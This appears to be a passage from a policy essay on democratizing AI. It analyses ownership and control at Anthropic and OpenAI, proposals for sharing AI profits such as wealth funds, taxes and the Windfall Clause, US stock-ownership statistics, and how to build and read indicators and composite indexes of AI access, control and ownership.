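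Anthropic's public shareholders are in nearly the same position as the 49% holder in the first example. The company warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The one exception is when most of the founders can't agree, in which case the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

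### The trust and the foundation

Anthropic's founders share control of the company with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. One seat was empty in October 2026. The members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trustees elect most of the board, so they could in principle replace a majority that took too many risks. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. The arrangement checks the founders, but it doesn't make the company democratic, because the public doesn't elect the trustees.

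OpenAI's ownership is harder to establish because the draft prospectus it submitted in June 2026 is confidential (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, after the company's reorganization in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

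Those percentages are probably out of date. Parameter, a financial news site, reports that OpenAI later raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. The new investors would have received about 14% of the company. If the Foundation didn't buy any of those shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%. The Polish technology site CentrumXP still puts Microsoft's stake at 27%, worth $135 billion, but it seems to have repeated the 2025 figures, since 27% of $852 billion would be $230 billion.

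The Foundation controls the company, regardless of the size of its stake, because it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain adds that the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and that only the Foundation can appoint directors, though others can also remove them. These powers are strong on paper, but seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also joined the company's board, so at first almost the same people would have represented both sides in any dispute. OpenAI said that one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year.

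### Who pays, who receives and who can cancel

There are at least six ways to share the returns from AI more widely.

| Mechanism | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and transfers | Profitable companies and their owners | Taxable profits or gains | Whoever the budget favors | The legislature |
| Windfall Clause | A company that has signed it | Profits above a share of world output | Causes the agreement names | Nobody alone, if the contract binds |
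| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Dividends, or a rule for withdrawals | Residents or the state | The legislature |
| Foundation shareholding | Other shareholders, who own less | A decision by the foundation's board | Recipients the board chooses | The board |
| Employee shares | Other shareholders | Time worked | Employees | The company, until the employee has earned the shares |
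| Public listing | The buyers of the shares | Dividends or a sale | The same buyers | Nobody, though new shares reduce each holder's fraction |

A profits tax works much like a nonvoting stake that the government did not have to buy. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $165.9 billion before tax and set aside $32.2 billion for income taxes, about 19%. That is nearly twice what a fund entitled to 10% of those profits would get. Microsoft owes the money to several governments, though, and much of its business has little to do with AI. A tax also gives no individual a claim to the revenue, because a legislature can spend it on cash payments, schools or the military.

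The Windfall Clause is a proposed promise by companies to donate extraordinary profits. If the threshold were 1% of world output, Microsoft would owe nothing until its net income of $133.7 billion had grown at least sevenfold. Such a high threshold means companies can expect signing to cost them little, but a dozen companies could each earn $500 billion a year and owe nothing.

### What a public wealth fund could pay

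Suppose a public fund owns 10% of a company that earns $100 billion a year and pays it all to shareholders. The fund receives $10 billion. If it divides the money among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, each gets about $29 a year.

Few companies pay out all their profit. Microsoft's dividends came to about 20% of its profit, and at that rate each person would get about $6. The fund would still have a claim on the profit the company kept. That profit normally makes the shares more valuable, and the fund could sell some of them to raise cash.

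The public's gain depends on both how the fund gets its shares and how many it holds. At the offering price, 10% of Anthropic would cost $150 billion, or about $440 per American. If the government bought those shares with tax money, the public would pay full price and gain only if Anthropic did better than investors already expected. If the company gave the fund new shares, voluntarily or because a law required it, wealth would move immediately from existing shareholders to the public.

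The proposals of 2026 mostly leave this open. In April, Altman wrote only that governments "may need to consider new economic models". In June, OpenAI said it would work with policymakers on an economic agenda that "contemplates" public wealth funds, along with tax changes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. It named no size or source of money for a fund and no contribution of its own, so it supported discussing a fund without committing itself to anything. That same month, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both suggested that the government should own part of the leading AI companies, which is more definite about where the shares would come from.

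A government stake can come with or without votes. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a claim on Intel's value but little control over the company. If a government fund voted its shares freely, it could restrain an AI company, but an elected leader could also use those votes to reward friends and punish critics. Having an independent manager vote the shares, or splitting the votes among citizens, would reduce that danger.

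### Foundations and employees

Foundations hold far more AI wealth than any public fund. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Anthropic put 846.8 million nonvoting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price, those shares are worth about $70 billion. The founders' pledges would add about $112 billion.

Critics dispute whether the OpenAI Foundation got enough. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, because it gave up its claim to the enormous profits OpenAI would make if it succeeded. OpenAI points to the warrant, which pays most if OpenAI succeeds, but the warrant depends on a tenfold rise over 15 years and so is worth much less than shares the Foundation could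 sell now.

The people a foundation helps have no right to its money, however large the foundation is. If the OpenAI Foundation decides to fund medical research, a family that has lost its income to automation can't demand a payment instead. State attorneys general can stop a charity from misusing its assets, but they generally can't make it fund one legitimate cause over another. A foundation therefore spreads the benefits of wealth, but a small board decides how to spend the money.

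Employees have a firmer claim because they own the shares they have earned. But AI companies have few employees, and most are well paid. Giving 20% of a company's stock to its 10,000 employees instead of one founder would make ownership much broader, but it would affect almost nobody outside the company.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it was selling about 956 million new Class A shares and that existing holders were selling another 24 million. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

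Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its initial public offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is at most 196 million shares, worth about $16 billion. But the whole offering was only about 5.4% of the company, so individual investors received at most 1.1% of the company through it.

They also paid for their shares, and someone who buys a share for $83 has only exchanged cash for stock of equal value and is no richer that day. Once a company is listed, ordinary people can buy shares and gain if it does better than the market expects, or lose if it does worse. The investor Ken Fisher told Newsweek that buyers often find better prices long after a company goes public. Most of the increase in Anthropic's value, from its founding to $1.5 trillion, had gone to people who owned shares before the public could buy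 any.

### Who owns company shares

Most people in the United States don't own enough stock for share ownership to spread the gains from AI widely. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series shows that the poorer half of households held 1.1% of these assets in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.0% a year earlier. The Motley Fool, using the same Federal Reserve accounts, reports that the richest 1% hold 50% and the richest 10% hold 87%, worth about $48 trillion. That leaves about 12% for the 40% of households in between.

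| US households by wealth | Share of company stock and mutual funds, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 37% |
| Next 40% | About 12% |
| Poorest 50% | 1.1% |

These percentages imply that households hold about $55 trillion in stocks and mutual funds, of which the poorer half holds about $600 billion, or roughly $9,000 per household. According to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, the richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion, which is roughly $100 million per household. If AI raised all share prices by 10%, the richest 1% would gain about $2.8 trillion and the poorer half about $60 billion.

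Ownership looks much more widely shared when measured by the number of people who own any stock. In 2022, 58% of American families owned stock, counting retirement accounts, but only 21% held individual shares directly. A family with $500 in a retirement fund counts the same toward the 58% as one with $500 million.

The 1.1% for early 2026 is partly a projection. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, the Federal Reserve's economists know the total value of each asset every quarter but learn who owns it from a survey held every three years. They interpolate between surveys and forecast the distribution after the latest one. The series also excludes stock that people own through workplace pension plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. Including that stock would raise the share of the middle groups most.

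The richest 1% held 31.7% of all US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the data began in 1989, according to CBS News. Company stock is more concentrated than wealth as a whole, so a rise in share prices tends to increase their share. This effect is stronger now because stocks make up more of household wealth. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that they made up a record 33% at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000.

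### Where the revenue and profit go

The argument that spreading returns reduces concentration depends on AI companies making profits to tax or distribute. Most leading developers don't report any. O'Brien reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money when OpenAI filed its draft prospectus in June 2026.

Model developers pass much of what customers pay them on to cloud and chip companies. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, CentrumXP reports, and OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. These figures are consistent with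 Gahntz's view that suppliers of chips and computing will do well whatever happens to model developers.

Investors can also profit while a company reports a loss. Mowshowitz explains that about $80 billion of Anthropic's losses came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the shares rise in value, so does what the company owes its lenders, and it has to record the increase as a loss. Over the same period, the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Amazon, one of the lenders, booked $16.8 billion in gains from Anthropic in the first quarter, partly from converting notes into shares, according to Fortune (2026).

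A Windfall Clause or a tax on Anthropic's reported profit would therefore have collected nothing while its backers gained many billions. Taxing the backers is possible but slow, since the United States generally taxes investors on such gains only when they sell. Past losses also delay revenue. If a company lost $10 billion a year for three years and earned $40 billion in the fourth, a 21% tax on the fourth year's profit would raise $8.4 billion, but only $2.1 billion if the company could deduct its earlier losses.

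Taxable profits arise largely at the suppliers, and may not arise at the developers for years. A fund that owned shares across the whole market would not have to guess which layer will earn the most, and it would gain when share prices rose even if the companies reported losses.

### How secure the claims are

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The dividend has lasted because it is popular, but residents can't count on any particular amount.

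An individual share is safer from politicians, because nobody can cancel it without compensation in a country with working courts. But the company can dilute it by issuing more shares, as OpenAI did when it raised $122 billion. Dilution doesn't always hurt existing shareholders, because they own a smaller part of a richer company, but it does if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth. At Anthropic, new stock can shrink the public's percentage of the company but can't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the votes.

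If everyone gets individual shares, poor people may have to sell theirs. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them quickly and cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A fund that can't spend its principal prevents this, but its beneficiaries have to rely on whoever runs it.

### Whether spreading wealth spreads power

Anthropic's share classes are strong evidence that wealth and control over a company can be held separately. Amazon has a stake worth many billions of dollars but almost no votes, while the founders could give away most of their fortunes and keep their majority of the votes. Amazon still has influence as a supplier, because Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. A household with a nonvoting share has no comparable influence.

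Wealth gives people more power outside the company. Rich owners can fund campaigns, lobbyists, newspapers and rival businesses, so taxing their gains would leave them with less to spend on politics. The recipients would gain much less influence than the rich lose. If a tax takes $10 billion from one investor and gives 340 million people $29 each, the investor loses much potential influence, but almost none of the recipients will spend their $29 on lobbying.

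Workers also have a kind of power that people living on dividends lack, because they can withhold their work. An employer who mistreats its workers may lose them, and a government that needs soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to serve. If AI replaced most jobs and everyone received a generous payment instead, income might become far more equal while ordinary people lost influence over companies and governments. They would still have their votes, which would then matter even more.

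### Dependence and bargaining power

Critics can object that such payments give the public a financial interest in protecting the companies that fund them. People who receive $5,000 a year from one AI company's profits have a reason to oppose breaking it up, delaying its next model for safety tests or letting a foreign rival compete. The company can then warn voters that every new rule will reduce their payments.

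The strength of this objection depends on where the customers live. In the example of the 10% fund, suppose competition forces the company to cut its prices by $50 billion a year, halving its profit. The payment drops from $29 per person to about $15. If all the customers live in the fund's country, residents save an average of $147 each, so they gain much more from lower prices than they lose in dividends. If 90% of sales are abroad, the savings at home are also about $15 per person and cancel out the loss. If the foreign share is even larger, residents would be better off financially if the company kept its market power.

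A broad fund reduces this conflict. Alaska's fund has invested its oil money in companies around the world, so its dividend doesn't depend on one oil company. A public fund that owned 10% of every large company would lose little when customers moved from one AI developer to another, but it would still lose when competition reduced profits overall.

Supporters reply that independent income gives people bargaining power. Someone who can pay the rent without a job can turn down a bad one, report an employer's misconduct or spend a year organizing a union. This argument is convincing for workers whom employers still need, provided the payment is large enough and the employer can't stop it. A payment of $29 wouldn't cover rent or other basic needs. Paying 340 million people $1,000 a month each would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A fund that received 10% of companies' profits could afford that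 only if those companies earned and paid out about $41 trillion a year, which is more than the annual output of the United States.

Taxes could cover more of the cost, since they can take more than 10% of profits and can fall on other income too. Payments that large would also make the government's budget depend heavily on the most profitable companies, giving those companies more leverage in negotiations over regulation. The bargaining argument is therefore strongest when many companies pay under a rule that none of them can change, and weakest when a single dominant developer pays voluntarily.

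### The four questions for distributed ownership

Distributing ownership of returns adds almost no actors who can build or run AI without the leader's permission. A foundation or wealth fund could use its money to start an independent developer or fund public computing power, but a claim on profits doesn't by itself provide either.

How easily the leader can take the returns back depends on what kind of claim people have to them. A company can stop a voluntary gift, and a legislature can cut a dividend. Shares in a person's own name are the hardest to take away, though a company can dilute them.

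Owners can block or reverse the leader's decisions only if they have control rights that can change the result. The public's 49.9% of the votes at Anthropic usually isn't enough to change it. The OpenAI Foundation can halt a release, but a small board exercises that power, and no citizen can make the board act.

A broad fund spreads returns more durably than a stake in one company. If one developer overtakes another, or profits move from models to chips, a fund that holds the whole market still owns part of the winner, while a stake in one company may become worthless when a rival produces a better model. Distributed ownership can therefore reduce the concentration of wealth for a long time, if the stakes are large and secure. It leaves market power and dependence mostly unchanged, and it limits political power mainly by leaving the richest owners less money to spend on politics.

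| Indicator | How to calculate it | Recent value or example |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer half's share of stock | Stock held by the poorer 50% of households ÷ all household stock | 1.1% in the US, early 2026 |
| Votes relative to money | Group's share of votes ÷ its share of the company's value | About 5 for Anthropic's founders, or 27 after their pledges |
| Public holders' Banzhaf power | Their decisive votes ÷ all decisive votes | 0% with 49% of the votes against a single holder of 51% |
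| Guaranteed payment per head | Yearly payments the law protects ÷ population | $0 for any payment a company or legislature can stop at will |

The poorer half's share of stock is the best single measure of whether ownership is spreading, but it covers every company, so it can't isolate AI. Anthropic's listing will allow a closer estimate, because large US investment managers have to disclose their holdings of listed shares every quarter. Analysts would then need to find out whose money those managers invest, since a fund company with 5% of Anthropic may be holding it for ten million savers or for a few hundred rich families.

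## A set of indicators and how to read them

A country can give everyone a free chatbot while nobody outside the company that runs it has a say in its rules. Neither a count of users nor a count of votes would show both facts, so the table has at least two indicators for each meaning. An indicator is a quantity with a stated formula and data source that stands for something nobody can observe directly, such as public control. The last column gives the easiest way to improve each number without improving what it stands for.

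| Indicator | Formula | Source and frequency | Counts as democratization if it | Easiest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights: lag on private benchmarks | Days since a public closed model first matched the best open model's score | Benchmark operators, monthly on a fixed day | Shortens | Train on similar questions |
| Open weights: independent operators | Companies running the leading open model on their own chips | Hosts' statements, quarterly | Rises | Count resellers |
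| Access: price of the strongest model | Yearly price of a plan that includes it ÷ output per person | Price lists and national accounts, quarterly | Falls | Allow only a few requests a day |
| Access: Gini of use | Gini coefficient of compute used per person, including nonusers | Providers' records, yearly | Falls while total use rises | Run AI for people who didn't ask for it |
| Access: internal-to-public gap | Days from a model's first internal use to the general release of it or an equal | Developers, for each model | Shortens without less testing | Start the clock late |
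| Governance: shared decisions | Decisions that need a public body's consent ÷ decisions on a fixed list | Laws and company charters, yearly | Rises | Fill the list with trivial decisions |
| Governance: contested adoption | Recommendations carried out against the organizer's earlier plan ÷ all that conflicted with it | Plans and audits, after each consultation | Rises | Publish an extreme plan, then give way |
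| Ownership: poorer half's stake | AI stock the poorer 50% hold, directly or through a public fund ÷ all AI stock | Surveys and filings, yearly | Rises | Create a fund that never pays anyone |
| Ownership: public holders' Banzhaf power | Times their votes are decisive ÷ all decisive votes | Company filings, yearly | Rises | Give votes to the founders' allies |
| Ownership: guaranteed payment | Yearly payments the law protects ÷ population | Laws and budgets, yearly | Rises | Cut another benefit by the same amount |
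| Public supply: share of compute | Publicly controlled capacity ÷ all AI capacity in the country | Program and company records, yearly | Rises | Count rented private chips as public |
| Public supply: use of committed chips | Chips that users are running ÷ chips committed | Program records, monthly | Rises | Commit fewer chips |

Somebody other than the company has to set the list of decisions in advance. The list might have ten entries, such as whether to release a new model, what the model may say about elections, and whether an army may use it. A company that needs a public body's consent for two of the ten scores 20%.

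The HHI and Aoki's dashboard of competition indices belong beside the table because they describe the market rather than any one meaning of "democratizing AI." I left out the AI Pluralism Index because a developer can score well on it without giving up control over any decisions.

### Whether a number measures what it names

Two studies can use the same formula but measure different things. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the HHI to calculate the effective number of actors in the supply chain for AI models and gets about 27.6. Menlo Ventures' survey of US companies implied at most 3.6. Menlo estimated shares of spending, while the supply-chain study counts recorded business ties between organizations, and a tie can be worth a billion dollars or very little. The supply-chain result also depends on the 36 model providers the researchers started from, and they would have taken a figure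 above 36 as a sign of incomplete coverage.

In the same study, the Gini coefficient and the effective number of actors both rose, roughly between the end of 2022 and June 2026. The two can rise together even though a higher Gini means more inequality and more effective actors means less concentration. Suppose a market goes from two equal firms to eight firms, four with 24% each and four with 1% each. The effective number of firms rises from 2 to 4.3, and the Gini rises from 0 to 0.46. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open-model downloads, explains that the HHI emphasizes the market leaders while the Gini takes all participants equally into account. The HHI is usually the better guide to concentration risk, because many tiny new firms do little harm.

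A Gini coefficient also does not measure the total amount. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) makes this point about consultation within a group. The Gini is 0 whether a committee's chair consults every member once a year or every day. Likewise, a country where each person sends a chatbot one question a year has perfectly equal use of AI, so the table counts a lower Gini only while total use rises.

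Some indicators use a substitute for the quantity they are meant to measure. The OECD compares countries' data centers by the electrical power they need, in megawatts, but points out that some of the electricity runs cooling and other equipment. If a public program measured its share of compute this way, an inefficient cooling system would make that share look larger.

### Missing figures and figures from companies

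Companies produce most of the data that these indicators need, and they are publishing less of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on disclosure. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, because the 2025 edition had new indicators and covered some new companies. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

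Developers disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The table's indicators require data on two of these, compute and use. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers on them scored considerably higher. A low score may therefore mean that a company is withholding information or that its staff didn't have time to report it.

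Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* notes that much of the data about AI comes from organizations with a stake in its success. Analysts can sometimes clean such data. For example, anyone can inflate a model's download count with a script, so *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This filter also removes real downloads of older models, but the researchers consider filtered downloads by far the most reliable measure of how widely people adopt open models.

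When a figure is missing, analysts can leave a gap or fill it with an estimate, often an average from similar countries. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, a ranking of 135 countries, the method for filling gaps moved Antigua and Barbuda and the State of Palestine by ten or more places. For the indicators in the table, it is more honest to report a range. For example, if a company needs public consent for one decision on the list of ten, doesn't need it for five, and won't say about the other four, its score is between 10% and 50%.

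### Numbers that become targets

Once people have a reason to raise an indicator, it becomes a worse measure of what it stood for, which economists call Goodhart's law. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, argues that governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy AI strategies, chasing patents and opening showcase institutions. One example is the United Arab Emirates, which hired top researchers, supposedly to climb the innovation rankings. I wouldn't put much weight on that example, because a country has many other reasons to hire good researchers, but a strategy document is certainly cheaper than a working public service.

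Pairing indicators makes cheating harder. A government can raise the percentage of committed chips in use by committing fewer chips, but this lowers the public share of compute. A company can improve the price indicator by offering its best model with tiny usage limits, but the Gini of use stays high because only people on expensive plans can use the model much. A fund that never pays anyone raises the poorer half's stake but leaves the guaranteed payment at zero.

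Pairing indicators doesn't catch every problem. A closed developer could shorten the open-weight lag by not releasing its next model, because the lag compares open models with the closed models available to the public. The internal-to-public gap would reveal this, but only the developer knows the dates needed to measure it.

### What national rankings capture

Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* reviews nine indexes, which use between 12 and 122 indicators and cover between 19 and 193 countries. Some measure how well a country can develop or adopt AI, some measure how it governs AI, and some do both. Seven of the nine produce an overall score.

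The indicators that Puerta Pereira lists measure capacity and access fairly well. The IMF's index includes the cost of internet access, for example, and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool counts supercomputers and openly available models. But the tool also counts total private investment, which would be the same whether the money went to a hundred companies or to one. None of these indicators shows who owns AI companies, how voting power in them is divided, or whether the public can overrule a developer.

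The AI and Democratic Values Index comes closest to measuring public control. It gives a country one point out of twelve for having an independent body to oversee AI, and another for having a process for meaningful public participation in AI policy. A country can get four points by endorsing international documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though an endorsement doesn't itself give the public a say over AI.

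The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives 60% of the weight to government AI policy, 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to civil society. Civil society's share has five equally weighted parts, so the indicator for whether the government includes civil society groups in AI policy makes up 2% of the total. Government misconduct also has little effect on the score, since a government that uses four or more AI systems in the index's "unacceptable risk" category loses only a tenth of its score.

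Indexes built on such different choices disagree. Levy Yeyati compared five of them and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Adding two indexes on governance and responsible AI reduced the average to 0.33. The responsible-AI index and Stanford's tool had a correlation of −0.44, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, compared with 4 for the United States. The indexes disagree partly because they cover different countries and years, but even their measures of innovation and research had an average correlation of only 0.58.

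### How an index turns many numbers into one

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's research center, sets out ten steps for building an index, from deciding what it should measure, through choosing indicators and filling gaps in the data, to testing and presenting the result. Much of the ranking depends on three choices made during these steps.

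One choice in building an index is how to normalize the data, which means putting prices, days and percentages on the same scale. A common method gives the best country 100, the worst 0, and the others a score based on where they fall between the two. Suppose a chatbot plan costs 0.3% of yearly output per person in the United States and 9% in India, and these are the best and worst values, so India scores 0. If a poorer country where the plan costs 40% then joins the index, India's score rises to 78, although its price hasn't changed.

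The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and adds that equal weights are weights too. If an index averaged all twelve indicators in the table equally, access would count for 25% and public governance for about 17%, only because I proposed three indicators for one and two for the other. Some designers give reliable data more weight, but the handbook warns that this penalizes whatever is hard to measure. Adeleke and colleagues give civil society 10%, partly because the data on it vary so much in availability and comparability. They hope to raise the weight as the data improve, but until then their index provides the least information about the part closest to public control.

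The last choice is how to combine the scores. In an ordinary weighted average, a high score in one area makes up for a low one elsewhere, and the weights determine by how much. If access has a weight of 60% and control 40%, a country that loses three points on control and gains two on access keeps the same total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, penalizes a very low score more heavily.

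### A country with access and a country with control

In a hypothetical Country A, the government pays for everyone to use a strong model, but one ministry decides all the rules with no right of appeal. In a hypothetical Country B, a regulator can block models and a citizens' panel writes binding rules for government chatbots, but many people can't afford a good plan. Country A scores 90 on access and 20 on control, while Country B scores 40 on access and 75 on control.

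| Method | Country A | Country B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% access, 40% control | 62 | 54 | A |
| 50% each | 55 | 57.5 | B |
| 40% access, 60% control | 48 | 61 | B |
| 60% access, 40% control, geometric mean | 49 | 51 | B |

The ranking reverses if the weights change from 60–40 to 50–50, or if they stay at 60–40 and the scores are combined with a geometric mean instead, even though nothing in either country has changed. More data couldn't show which weights are right, because choosing them means judging how much access would make up for a loss of control.

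Real indexes have the same problem. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated their ranking with different methods. Norway came first each time, but South Africa, ranked 77th, could be anywhere from 48th to 79th, and China, ranked 42nd, anywhere from 40th to 72nd. Those ranges leave out rankings calculated with geometric means, which changed the ranks most, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Supporters of a single score argue that it attracts attention and that few people will read a dozen separate numbers. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) offers a compromise by publishing a ranking but letting users change the weights. The OECD's AI Index (2026) combines its data into a composite score but also publishes country profiles, and the OECD says the index isn't intended as a ranking.

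I would publish a profile of AI democratization with one row for each meaning and no total. A single score works when its parts measure roughly the same thing, as with an average lag across several private benchmarks. Access and control are different things, and giving someone a better chatbot doesn't give them the right to appeal a ministry's decision. A newspaper that insists on a total should at least print the weights and the range of ranks that other reasonable weights would give.

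### Four events in the table

One way to test a set of indicators is to imagine events that clearly serve one meaning of "democratizing AI" and check which indicators change. For example, a developer might release a very strong open-weight model, a company might give a whole country free access to its service, the public might hold a binding vote on one set of a model's rules, or a public fund might buy 10% of an AI company in nonvoting shares. A dash means no direct effect.

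| Indicator | Open-weight release | Free national service | Binding vote | Nonvoting shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on private benchmarks | Shortens | – | – | – |
| Independent operators | Rises | – | – | – |
| Price of the strongest model | May fall later | Falls to 0 if the service includes it | – | – |
| Gini of use | Unclear | Falls if nonusers join | – | – |
| Internal-to-public gap | – | – | May lengthen | – |
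| Shared decisions | – | – | Rises | – |
| Contested adoption | – | – | Rises if the company had planned otherwise | – |
| Poorer half's stake | – | – | – | Rises |
| Public holders' Banzhaf power | – | – | – | – |
| Guaranteed payment | – | – | – | Rises only if the law protects it |
| Public share of compute | – | Rises only if the state adds its own machines | – | – |
| Use of committed chips | – | – | – | – |

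The open-weight release immediately shortens the lag, and the number of operators rises as hosts install the model. Its effect on the Gini coefficient of use is unclear, partly because people who run a model on their own machines don't appear in any provider's records. The release could make usage more equal without the indicator showing it.

In the earlier example of five income groups, the Gini of AI use was 0.65. If the free service added 50 units to each group's use, the Gini would fall to 0.47. But the service could make the country more dependent on one company. If that company's market share rose from 40% to 80% and its two rivals fell from 30% to 10% each, the HHI would rise from 3,400 to 6,600. None of the twelve indicators would show this increase, which is the main reason to print the HHI next to them.

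The binding vote raises shared decisions from 0 to 10% if the model's rules are one of the ten entries on the list. By itself, the vote doesn't change access or ownership, but if the company has to wait for it before releasing the model, the internal-to-public gap gets longer, so more control can delay access.

The share purchase has the most misleading effect. Suppose the poorer half of households own 1.1% of the company, and a fund that belongs equally to all residents buys 10% from the existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The poorer half then own about 1% directly and 5% through the fund, or about 6% in total. But taxpayers are no richer if they paid the full market price for the shares. Banzhaf power stays at zero because the shares have no votes, and the guaranteed payment also stays at zero unless a law protects it.

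Existing indexes would treat these events unevenly. Stanford's tool counts open models, so the release would raise the score of the country where the developer is based. None of the indicators in Puerta Pereira's review would directly register the fund, and a vote on one company's rules would probably not count as participation in national AI policy.

### Which missing data matter most

The most useful missing figures are the two dates needed to calculate the internal-to-public gap. Congress could add both dates to the transparency reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require from large developers. The European Commission could ask for them when it evaluates a model.

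The figures should include models that the company never releases. Suppose a developer has released three models after holding each for 60 days, and has kept a fourth, much stronger model to itself for 400 days so far. The average gap for released models is 60 days, but that average leaves out the most concerning model. Developers may object that reporting an unreleased model would reveal to rivals how far ahead they are. A regulator could receive the dates immediately and publish them six months later, or publish only the longest gap in the industry.

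The next records show how much compute people use, by country and type of plan. National statistical offices already collect confidential figures from companies and publish totals, and a law could let them do the same with the largest AI services. The OECD also finds market-share data difficult to obtain. Competition authorities can usually demand sales records during an investigation, but regular reporting would let them see market changes before opening one.

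Securities regulators could require large private AI companies to publish who holds their voting rights and who is entitled to their profits. Anthropic's filing made it possible to calculate how much power its public shareholders have, while OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. Fund managers could report how their clients' holdings are split between rich and poor households without naming anyone.

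Governments could begin by publishing data on their own programs, which would need no new law. India, for example, could publish every month the share of its committed chips in use and the number of applicants still waiting. Companies are unlikely to fill the gaps in their own data voluntarily. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest, and a company that publishes a figure by choice can stop the following year, as AI21 Labs did.
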